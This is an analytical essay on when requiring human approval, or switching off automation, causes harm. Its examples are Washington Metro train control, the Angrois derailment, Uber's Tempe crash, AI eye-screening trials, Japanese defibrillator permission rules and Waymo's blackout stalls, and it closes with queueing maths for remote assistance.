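WMATA's presentation in June 2026 gave an average of 7.5 overruns a day. The 2025 count of 538 overruns would average only about four a day, even if all of them had happened after the whole network went automatic in mid-June. Either overruns became more common or the two organisations count them differently.

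In the first weeks of automatic operation on the Red Line, 119 of 133 overruns happened in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025), but people caused some of them. WMATA traced the problem partly to two buttons that let operators interrupt the automatic stop. An operator who took over close to the platform had little distance left to stop the train. WMATA told operators not to press one button and to limit their use of the other.

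Other causes lie in the equipment. WMSC (2026) attributes much of the remaining problem to one type of railcar, the 7000 series. It reported in May 2026 that WMATA was extending a software update from 32 of these cars to 64. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) quotes WMSC engineer Paul Smith calling the system "very much antiquated technology".

WMSC nevertheless left automatic driving on. Its chief executive at the time, David Mayer, told FOX 5 that he wanted to give WMATA a chance to solve the problem. WMSC attached conditions, including extra protection for track workers near platforms and a schedule for disabling one of the buttons. This response was better targeted than the one in 2009, because it addressed what was going wrong and kept the rest.

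### Would automatic driving have prevented trains from passing red signals?

WMATA's strongest safety claim is that no train in automatic mode passed a red signal in the year after the whole network went automatic. Passing a red signal is more dangerous than missing a platform, because there may be another train on the track ahead.

But automatic driving could have prevented few of the earlier cases. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) reviewed all 42 since January 2021. Of these, 23 involved maintenance vehicles or trains in rail yards, where automatic driving is not available. Another 13 happened on the main line when operators had to drive by hand, such as when trains in both directions shared one track. Automatic driving could have prevented the other six.

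Six cases in 52 months is about 1.4 a year. If they occur at random, the chance of a year with none is roughly one in four even if nothing has changed, so such a year is only weak evidence of improvement. Metro also uses automatic driving only in easier conditions, and people drive in bad weather or when workers are on the track. A simple comparison of the two modes will therefore make automatic driving look safer than it is.

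The total number of red-signal overruns has not fallen. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counted 11 in the first half of 2026, against 12 in all of 2025. Numbers this small can change a lot by chance, but they show that restoring automatic driving did not end the overruns.

Two of the 2026 cases involved trains moving without their normal protection. In February, near West Falls Church, an operator whose ATP was off did not keep to the required 15 mph. In March, near Huntington, an operator switched to a mode for moving without speed commands and did not get a controller's permission first. WMSC then checked seven other uses of that mode and found that operators had gotten permission in six.

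Permission did not guarantee that people followed the other rules. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) examined an evening in February when four trains in a row lost their speed commands at Capitol South station. A controller let each operator turn ATP off and reserved the track ahead. The rules also required that passengers get off and that the train stay under a 15 mph limit. The controller applied both precautions to the first train, but the next three left with passengers on board and no such limit.

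The evidence from Washington indicates that fifteen years of driving trains by hand made passengers' journeys longer, cost WMATA money, and may have led to a few more red-signal overruns. There is no good evidence that it caused any deaths. Supporters of automation can no longer treat the Metro as an untried case, and the debate has moved on to trains with nobody in the cab. Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a* (2026) reports that Washington officials have advanced a plan that could put one line fully under computer control.

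### Santiago de Compostela

In Spain, the missing system was train protection, and the loss was much greater. On 24 July 2013, an express train derailed on a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela, killing about 80 people. The speed limit on the curve was 80 km/h. The train entered it at 191 km/h, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024).

The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone with the train's guard, who wanted to arrange which track to use at a later station. The call lasted 100 seconds, and Garzón lost track of where he was. A train travelling at 200 km/h covers about five and a half kilometres in that time.

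The line had two protection systems. The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) continuously checks a train's speed and brakes if the driver is going too fast. It needs equipment beside the track and on the train. ASFA, an older Spanish system, acts only at beacons on the track, and none of them checked trains' speed on the approach to this curve.

The trackside ERTMS equipment stopped a few kilometres before the curve where the train derailed, and the ERTMS equipment on the train was switched off. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, explains that the equipment on the train had been running out of memory and failing to read some trackside beacons, which caused unwanted stops and delays. In June 2012, the train operator, Renfe, switched it off with the approval of Adif, which manages the tracks. Adif initially approved this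 for a month, but the equipment was still off when the train derailed 13 months later.

Switching the train's equipment back on would not have provided automatic braking at the curve without working trackside equipment too. One court expert, the engineer César Mariñas Dávila, testified that the accident would not have happened if ERTMS had been working as far as kilometre 88, which is beyond the curve. Working equipment on the train might still have helped, because a driver leaving an ERTMS area has to acknowledge a prompt about the change to the older system, and Garzón could have realised from the prompt where he was. Two other specialists went further and testified that the system would have stopped the train in time.

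Spain's official accident inquiry focused on Garzón's speed and his failure to brake. The European Union's rail agency reviewed the inquiry in 2016 and concluded that it was not independent, because staff from companies involved with the line had taken part. The agency also criticised the inquiry for stressing one person's error over the underlying causes.

Contractors had warned that the curve was a possible derailment risk and recommended ERTMS there, according to Railvolution. Bustos adds that engineers at Ineco, a state-owned company, had advised against running this type of train without the system. Adif did not carry out a risk assessment for the curve.

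### Two verdicts

In July 2024, a judge convicted Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former safety director, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. In a final ruling in January 2026, an appeal court upheld Garzón's sentence but cleared Cortabitarte by two votes to one.

The majority gave three reasons. No law at the time clearly required an extra risk study. The prosecution had not proved with near certainty that such a study would have led Adif to restore ERTMS and so prevented the derailment. The judges also thought they should assess the decisions by what people knew in 2011. The dissenting judge argued that European standards did require a risk assessment before the line opened, and that omitting it had placed the whole burden on the driver.

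A safety analyst can accept the acquittal and still list the missing protection as a cause. The court required near certainty, a much higher standard than the 66 percent that Australian investigators use, and applied it to a longer chain of events. It asked whether a risk study would have changed Adif's decision, as well as whether ERTMS would have stopped the train.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

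The Santiago case fits this idea only in part. Garzón was the nearest human and is the only person whose conviction stands. But slowing the train was his job and he could have done it at any time before the curve, so his control was not limited. He lacked a system to catch his mistake. Renfe and its insurer also have to pay more than €22 million in compensation, so he did not bear all the consequences.

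The idea is more useful for showing what a verdict does not fix. After the derailment, Adif identified more than 300 places on its network where the permitted speed changed significantly, and punishing one driver did not protect trains at any of them.

Approval rules can create moral crumple zones too. When an organisation requires a person to approve a machine's actions, it can blame that person if something goes wrong. If the person has too little time or information to refuse, the rule shifts responsibility to them without reducing harm.

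### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself with a human on the loop, an operator who sat behind the wheel. In an investigation completed in 2019, the NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds to impact | What happened |
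|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle. It later changes its classification several times. |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause before acting. |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

Two kinds of emergency braking were unavailable. The first was the one Volvo built into the car. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

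The second was Uber's. Its engineers worried about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it, so they added the one-second pause to give the system time to check the danger or the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the pause began and hit Herzberg at 39. By a rough calculation, braking hard from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed to between 15 and 25 mph, depending on how fast the brakes responded. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at those speeds.

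Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the simulations are still some of the stronger counterfactual evidence of harm from withheld autonomy, because they tested a system that was already in the car and had been turned off.

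Tempe was also a delegation harm. Uber's software was driving with more autonomy than its abilities justified, and it failed to recognise a person crossing the road. Another system that might have corrected it was not allowed to act, and an account that left out either failure would be misleading.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months before the crash.

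Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. As at Santiago, the operator had made a real mistake, but her employer had designed a system in which that mistake could kill someone. The car alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, which left her no time to decide what to do. She could have prevented the crash only by watching the road continuously, with no help from the car.

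### Comparing the reasons

After the collision, WMATA turned off automatic driving because it no longer trusted the technology. That can be sensible for a few weeks while investigators look for the fault. Once they have found it, leaving automatic driving off makes sense only if that is the part that failed. In Washington a different part had failed, and the authority needed a separate programme of repairs to make its trains safer.

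Renfe's reason was that the system was unreliable, which is harder to dismiss because it did cause unwanted stops. Needless alarms had also led a sailor on USS Stark to silence the missile warning and some F-16 pilots to switch off their ground warnings. While a system is off, something else has to do its job. At Angrois, a beacon could have enforced a lower speed before the curve. Someone also needed the authority to stop the trains or demand a new decision when the month-long approval ran out.

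Uber was trying to prevent its driving system and Volvo's emergency braking from interfering with each other. The concern was legitimate, because switching on both without any changes could have caused new accidents, but engineers could solve the problem. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radar frequency, removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own system was driving.

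## Comparing waiting with not waiting in medical trials

After an accident, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the wait, as Volvo did by simulating the Tempe crash 20 times with its own braking system switched on. Medical researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a wait, because many patients face the same one and a clinic can remove it for half of them.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients wait. Chance takes no account of how ill, wealthy or careful someone is, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to record. The patients who wait then show what would have happened to the others:

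average effect of not waiting = success rate without the wait − success rate with the wait

A trial also counts the patients for whom nothing went wrong, so it avoids the selection bias of accident records. But it gives only an average and can't show what would have happened to a particular patient. It measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, which may include much more than the wait.

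### Eye exams during a diabetes visit

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Early treatment can often stop it from getting worse, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. The exams usually require a separate appointment with an eye specialist, and many patients never go. With autonomous AI, a staff member photographs the retina during an ordinary diabetes visit, and software diagnoses the patient without a doctor looking at the picture.

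*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 American patients aged 8 to 21 to two groups. One group of 81 was assigned to an AI eye exam on the spot, and all of them completed an exam. The other 83 got a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. Of these, 18 completed an exam within six months, or 22 percent after the researchers excluded one patient who had joined another screening study.

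Much of that difference comes from the trial's design. The AI group had the exam before going home, while the others had to make an appointment and travel to it. A clinic could also photograph every patient on the spot and send the pictures to a human reader, without requiring a second trip. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparison but chose specialist referral because it is the standard of care. ACCESS therefore measures the harm from sending patients elsewhere, and an unknown part of that harm comes from the need for a human judgement. Six months is also a short period for an exam that many patients have once a year.

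The AI found signs of disease in 25 of the 81 patients in its group, and 16 of the 25 (64 percent) saw a specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 percent in the referral group, but those patients had heard only that they should have a check, while the 25 had just heard that something was wrong with their eyes.

A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs judged that the AI had caught every case of disease but had correctly cleared only 78.9 percent of the patients without it, which implies that about ten of the 25 had the disease and 15 were false alarms. If the disease was equally common in the referral group, about ten patients there had it too. None of the 18 who went for an exam had it, so all ten would still have been undiagnosed after six months. This rough estimate is a better guide to the harm from the referral route than the headline figures are.

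One of the trial's authors works with Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the AI. American regulators had not cleared the system for patients this young.

### Hearing the result now or in a few days

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda came much closer to isolating the effect of waiting. Between March and July 2021, four clinics used AI to screen 823 adults with diabetes and flagged 275 for referral. The trial randomly assigned 136 of these patients to hear the result immediately and the other 139 to hear it three to five days later, after a human had graded their photographs. Within 30 days of hearing, 70 patients in the immediate group (51.5 percent) had gone to the referral appointment, compared with 55 in the waiting group (39.6 percent).

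The AI had examined and flagged everyone in both groups, so the main difference between them was the wait for approval. Telling patients at once brought in about one extra person for every eight told. But the result is only just statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points.

The two groups also received their results in different ways. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), the immediate group received a colour-coded report at the clinic, while the waiting group got text messages and phone calls. Some of the benefit may come from hearing the result in person, which a human grader at the clinic could also provide.

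During the wait of three to five days, the clinics lost contact with patients, who had gone home and back to other concerns. The timing condition alone would not count this wait as harmful, because retinopathy usually takes far longer than that to threaten someone's sight. The waiting group also had just as long to attend, because the 30 days started when each patient heard the result. An approval step can therefore cause harm long before the decision window closes if the next step depends on someone who may not come back.

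Leigh and colleagues combined ACCESS and RAIDERS with four studies that did not assign patients at random. The table shows the share of patients who attended a specialist appointment.

| Study | With AI | Comparison group | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, United States | 64% | 22% | The comparison group had no result yet |
| RAIDERS, Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | Report in person against texts and calls |
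| Liu, United States | 55% | 19% | Staff phoned the AI group to book appointments |
| Li, China | 78% | 58% | The AI group also got treatment advice |
| Dow, United States | 36% | 12% | The comparison group came from an earlier period |
| Chotcomwongse, Thailand | 89% | 71% or 77% | The AI group got automatic reminders |

Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group in different parts of their review. On average, patients in the AI groups were nearly twice as likely to attend, but the reviewers rated the evidence as low-certainty because the results varied so much. The largest gains, about 37 to 42 percentage points, came where clinics had previously referred every patient with diabetes without screening them first. Where AI replaced human graders, the gains were about 12 to 24 points, which is a better guide to how much waiting for a person reduces attendance. The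 smallest gain in that range came from RAIDERS, the only randomized trial among those studies.

A larger trial could narrow the range. The protocol for *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* assigns 2,364 people to either an immediate AI result or the usual wait of two to four weeks. Its main measure includes only patients who actually have disease that needs referral, so false positives cannot inflate it.

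### From an appointment to saved sight

Neither ACCESS nor RAIDERS measured whether patients' sight was better as a result. For that to happen, a patient has to have the exam, hear the result, see a specialist, get treatment and respond to it, and the trials tracked patients only as far as the specialist visit. Even in the immediate group in Rwanda, nearly half of the patients had not gone to a specialist within 30 days.

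Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that T. Y. Alvin Liu's team at Johns Hopkins found that clinics made more referrals when they used AI, and then had to study whether patients acted on them. The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* quotes another study's warning that even perfect screening will not improve results across a population unless patients can get treatment afterwards.

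Estimating cases of blindness from the RAIDERS result would require three more numbers: how many of the extra visitors needed treatment, how many received it, and how many would otherwise have gone later without losing any sight. Without these, the trial supports only a claim about missed appointments.

### A doctor's permission for each shock

In a cardiac arrest, waiting can do harm within minutes. Some patients have ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that an electric shock can stop. If the shock comes too late, the rhythm may have changed to one that a shock cannot correct.

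In the early 1990s, Japan created a new class of ambulance technicians who could give defibrillator shocks, but only on a doctor's instruction. Crews sent the patient's heart trace to a doctor, who decided whether they could give a shock (Sekimoto, Rahman and colleagues, 2007, *The Defibrillation System of Basic Emergency Medical Technicians in Japan*). Nakahara, Nagao and colleagues (2021) report in *Task-shift Model in Pre-hospital Care and Standardized Nationwide Data Collection in Japan* that while crews waited, the patient's heart rhythm sometimes changed to one that a shock could not treat.

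The rule requiring a doctor's approval before a shock existed because Japanese law reserved medical treatment for doctors, and two medical associations doubted that ambulance crews, whose basic training took 135 hours, could perform advanced procedures well. That objection weakened when a government review credited the technicians' care with more than 1,000 cases in which a patient was alive a month later. In 2003, Japan let them give shocks without asking a doctor first. The change may have been narrower than it sounds, because *The number of prehospital defibrillation shocks and 1-month survival* reports that crews working under the 2005 and 2010 guidelines still needed a doctor's approval for second and third shocks.

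Survival improved over the same years. Iwami, Nichol and colleagues (2009) followed cardiac arrests from May 1998 to December 2006, during which the median time from collapse to first shock fell from 19 to 9 minutes. Among patients with ventricular fibrillation whose collapse somebody saw, the share who were alive a month later with good brain function rose from 6 percent (6 of 96) to 16 percent (49 of 297).

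It would be wrong to credit all of this to the end of the permission rule. People also called for help sooner, with the median time from collapse to call falling from four minutes to two. National figures from Nakahara and colleagues show what else was changing:

| | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance units with a technician who could give shocks | 37% | 63% | 82% |
| Patients who received CPR from a bystander | 20% | 28% | 35% |
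| Patients alive after one month | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

In 1998, most ambulances carried nobody who could give a shock, even with permission. Adding technicians to those ambulances could have greatly shortened the median time without a change in the rule. Survival did rise faster after 2002 than before, which fits the idea that asking permission had led to deaths. But the government also let members of the public use defibrillators from July 2004, and let some technicians insert breathing tubes from that year and give adrenaline from 2006.

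Iwami and colleagues found that each minute of delay before the shock was associated with a 16 percent reduction in a patient's odds of surviving with good brain function. Suppose, for illustration, that getting permission takes two minutes. That wait would lower survival from the 16 percent seen at the end of the study to about 12 percent, or four fewer survivors in every hundred such patients. This rough calculation assumes that the delay itself causes the deaths, but patients who get a late shock may also have collapsed in places where everything else takes longer.

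The permission rule did not prevent good results everywhere in Japan. Sekimoto and colleagues listed it among four possible reasons for the country's poor results in the 1990s, along with too little CPR from bystanders. Yet in the four communities they compared, 21 to 40 percent of patients with ventricular fibrillation and a witnessed collapse survived while the rule was in force, about the same share as in Western countries. These communities were exceptional, with well-motivated crews and many bystanders willing to help, and the numbers were small. The researchers concluded that overall survival was low mainly because few Japanese patients had a rhythm that a shock could correct.

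Survival figures for public defibrillators don't show how much acting without permission helps, because they compare different mixes of patients. In 2018, 48 percent of the patients whom bystanders had shocked survived in good condition, against 9 percent of all patients with a witnessed collapse from a heart problem. The registry records bystanders' use of a defibrillator only for patients with a shockable rhythm, who have the best chance from the start. A randomized trial would have put such patients in both groups.

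### What the doctor adds

The best trial evidence for AI in screening comes from a system that kept doctors involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

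Keeping a human in the loop clearly did not cancel out the benefit of the AI. But radiologists read the images in both groups, so the trial cannot show what would have happened if the AI had decided alone. Ohio State University's *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses* describes a randomized trial of an assistant for ophthalmologists that has the same limit. Both trials tested whether AI helps doctors, but neither tested whether doctors improve the AI's decisions, which is what the case for an approval rule depends on.

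A doctor who reviews only the patients an AI has flagged can remove false alarms but cannot find the cases it missed. When the disease is rare, most of the flags can be false alarms. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested an early system on 193 patients. It flagged 17, of whom only two needed a referral. The system correctly cleared 92 percent of the patients who didn't need one, but a good reviewer could have spared the other 15 an unnecessary referral.

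Algorithms can also miss patients who need a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of seven algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The weakest caught only 51 percent of the patients who needed a referral, and the strongest caught 86 percent. With the weakest, about half of these patients would never have reached the reviewer.

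The reviewer also has to be better than the AI at spotting its mistakes. In a Spanish screening programme that Ansari and colleagues summarise, family doctors caught 87.1 percent of the cases that needed a referral, while the AI caught 96.9 percent. If those doctors could overrule the AI, they might reject some of its correct answers. Something like this may have happened in a study of Mexican patients, where ophthalmologists caught 87.3 percent of cases alone and 93.3 percent with an AI's help, but the AI alone caught about 95 percent. If the doctors and the AI judged the same photographs, the doctors must sometimes have rejected a correct warning. They may have made up for it by removing false alarms.

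*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how doctors work with an AI's suggestions. Two ophthalmologists marked damaged spots on retinal photographs, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the AI's marks. With the AI's marks, they confirmed more spots, mostly tiny ones that are easy to miss, but were no faster. The study covered only 36 pairs of images, and the higher count doesn't prove that every extra spot was real, since a reviewer who trusts the AI too much would also confirm more.

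Dow's Stanford study comes closest to testing an approval step as a whole, because it included a hybrid system in which specialists checked the AI's results. Kim and colleagues report that the hybrid caught 95.5 percent of cases and correctly cleared 98.2 percent of other patients. But only 11.7 percent of the patients it referred saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days, according to Ansari and colleagues, about the same as with human graders alone and a third of the rate for the AI alone. The comparison is imperfect because the systems ran at different times and the hybrid also referred people whose photographs were unreadable, who had less reason to think they were ill.

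The ACCESS and RAIDERS figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an AI flags 25 patients, ten of whom have the disease, and patients go to a specialist at the rates seen in Rwanda. If the clinic tells them all at once, about five patients with the disease and eight without it see a specialist. Now suppose a doctor first spends a few days checking the photographs and removes 12 of the 15 false alarms and, by mistake, one real case. About four patients with the disease and one without it then see a specialist. The check spares six or seven people a needless visit, but one or two fewer patients with the disease see a specialist.

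A clinic with very few specialist appointments might accept that. It could also tell patients the AI's result immediately and book the appointment, then have a doctor review the photographs before the date and cancel unnecessary visits. Some patients would worry for a few days about a disease they did not have, but every patient would go home with a result.

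## Counting how many machines one person can answer

The patients in Rwanda waited because a grader needed a few days to look at their photographs. When one person answers requests from many machines, a machine can wait a long time for an answer that takes only seconds to give, because other requests came first. This happened to driverless taxis across San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

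A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and by default it stays stopped in the road until the assistant answers. The assistant is a human in the loop who gives advice but does not steer.

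Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to its depots. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help.

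The company's blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo attributed the stalls to a backlog caused by a "concentrated spike" in requests. The company had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars.

Outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that California loses power all the time, so Waymo should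 have expected this.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed that some of the cars were blocking each other, so answering one car might not have helped until another moved.

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo product director explains that cars in the affected area no longer need to contact remote staff when traffic lights are out. Waymo has therefore dropped the approval step where it caused the most trouble, which suggests the company believes the step prevented few mistakes there. But its filing doesn't include how many times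 a remote assistant told a car not to go, so nobody outside the company can calculate a catch rate.

### What the stalled cars delayed

The best record of the harm is the city's filing to the same commission, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of emergency crews:

- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a car to make room for other crews.
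- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Soon after 5:32 p.m., a car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although another crew had already reached the fire.

The backlog probably does not explain the first case, which happened more than two hours before requests surged. The other two cases fit Waymo's account. Stalled cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

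Dispatchers who wanted Waymo to move its cars also had to wait. They called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were on hold for most of the time, including most of one 53-minute call. Waymo later said that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

The city acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its filing does not include what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance, and neither side attributes a death or injury to the stalled cars in its filing. Some accounts exaggerate the number of cars involved. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent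 of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car.

The larger harm, which has not happened so far, is that hundreds of stalled cars could block fire engines and evacuation routes in an earthquake. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with such an emergency. The city asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. By March 2026, the commission's proceeding and a city hearing had produced data and an apology from Waymo, but no independent finding on the cause.

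### How a queue grows

Suppose one person answers requests from a fleet of machines. An answer takes 30 seconds on average, so the person can give 120 an hour. Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and some answers take longer than others. Under the standard assumptions for such a queue, the mean time from a request to its answer is:

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

μ is the number of requests the person can answer in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. At 60 requests an hour, the mean time is 1/60 of an hour, or one minute.

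| Requests per hour | Share of time the person is busy | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 14% |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes | 72% |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour | 97% |
| 120 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

The delay grows so quickly because the person cannot use a quiet minute to answer requests that have not arrived yet. At 60 requests an hour, the person has enough quiet minutes to clear the backlog from the busy ones, but at 110 they have very few.

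If each machine asks two questions an hour, a manager who looks only at averages would conclude that one person can handle 60 machines. But the backlog would then never stop growing. The right number depends on the decision window. The chance that an answer takes longer than a time t is:

P = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

If 99 percent of answers must arrive within five minutes, μ − λ has to be at least 55 an hour, which leaves room for about 65 requests an hour, or 32 machines. If the limit is one minute, the person can't meet the 99 percent target however few machines there are, because about one answer in seven takes longer than a minute even without a queue.

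A shared team does better than the same number of people working separately, because anyone who is free can take the next request. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to the company's *Advice not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, but whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Edward Markey's questions disclosed this frequency.

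To check a company's staffing, a regulator needs to know how often its cars request help, and published test data are a poor substitute. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) estimated how many remote staff driverless cars would need, using reports of how often test cars had to stop driving themselves. The figure for Waymo was once every 11,154 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would need help about twice an hour, which one person could easily provide. Waymo employs 70 people at a time for this work, so its cars probably request advice far more often.

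### When every car asks at once

The formula assumes that machines send requests independently of one another. This assumption fails in a blackout, when many cars send requests at about the same time for the same reason.

Suppose that 60 cars ask at the same moment and no others ask for the rest of the hour. The average is still 60 requests an hour, but the person needs half an hour to answer them all. The mean time to an answer rises to about 15 minutes, from one minute when requests arrived independently. Only about four cars get an answer within two minutes.

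Answering all 60 cars in two minutes would take about 15 people, who would be idle for the other 58 minutes. Sharing a team across several cities helps only if the other cities are quiet. Daw and colleagues also found that requests arriving in batches have a pronounced effect on a remote support centre. Their batches came from a proposed system in which a car sends different people many simulated versions of what might happen next, but the effect on the queue is similar.

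In a real blackout, requests can keep coming after the first burst. A car that gets through one dark junction may have to ask again at the next, and stalled cars cause traffic jams that can lead to more requests. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that Waymo's problem was more than a shortage of staff. If all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have given them in 50 minutes. The requests may have been concentrated in a short period or taken much longer to answer, fewer assistants may have been available that evening, or the system may have assigned requests badly, as Smith suspected.

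When requests have a common cause, one answer can deal with many of them. With Waymo's new software, a single message about a power cut can remove the need for hundreds of separate confirmations, but a mistake in that message could affect hundreds of cars.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortening the queue for a human answer does not help if the answer is wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

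Standing still was the right default action in Austin, unlike in San Francisco, but the approval step led to an illegal manoeuvre instead. The cars would not necessarily be safer without assistants. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update while federal regulators were examining similar incidents, which suggests that the software, too, had been making mistakes around school buses.

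### Several AI agents sharing one person

Someone who supervises several AI agents can also become a bottleneck, but an agent often has more options than a car at a junction. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also send a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The agent can keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

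Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

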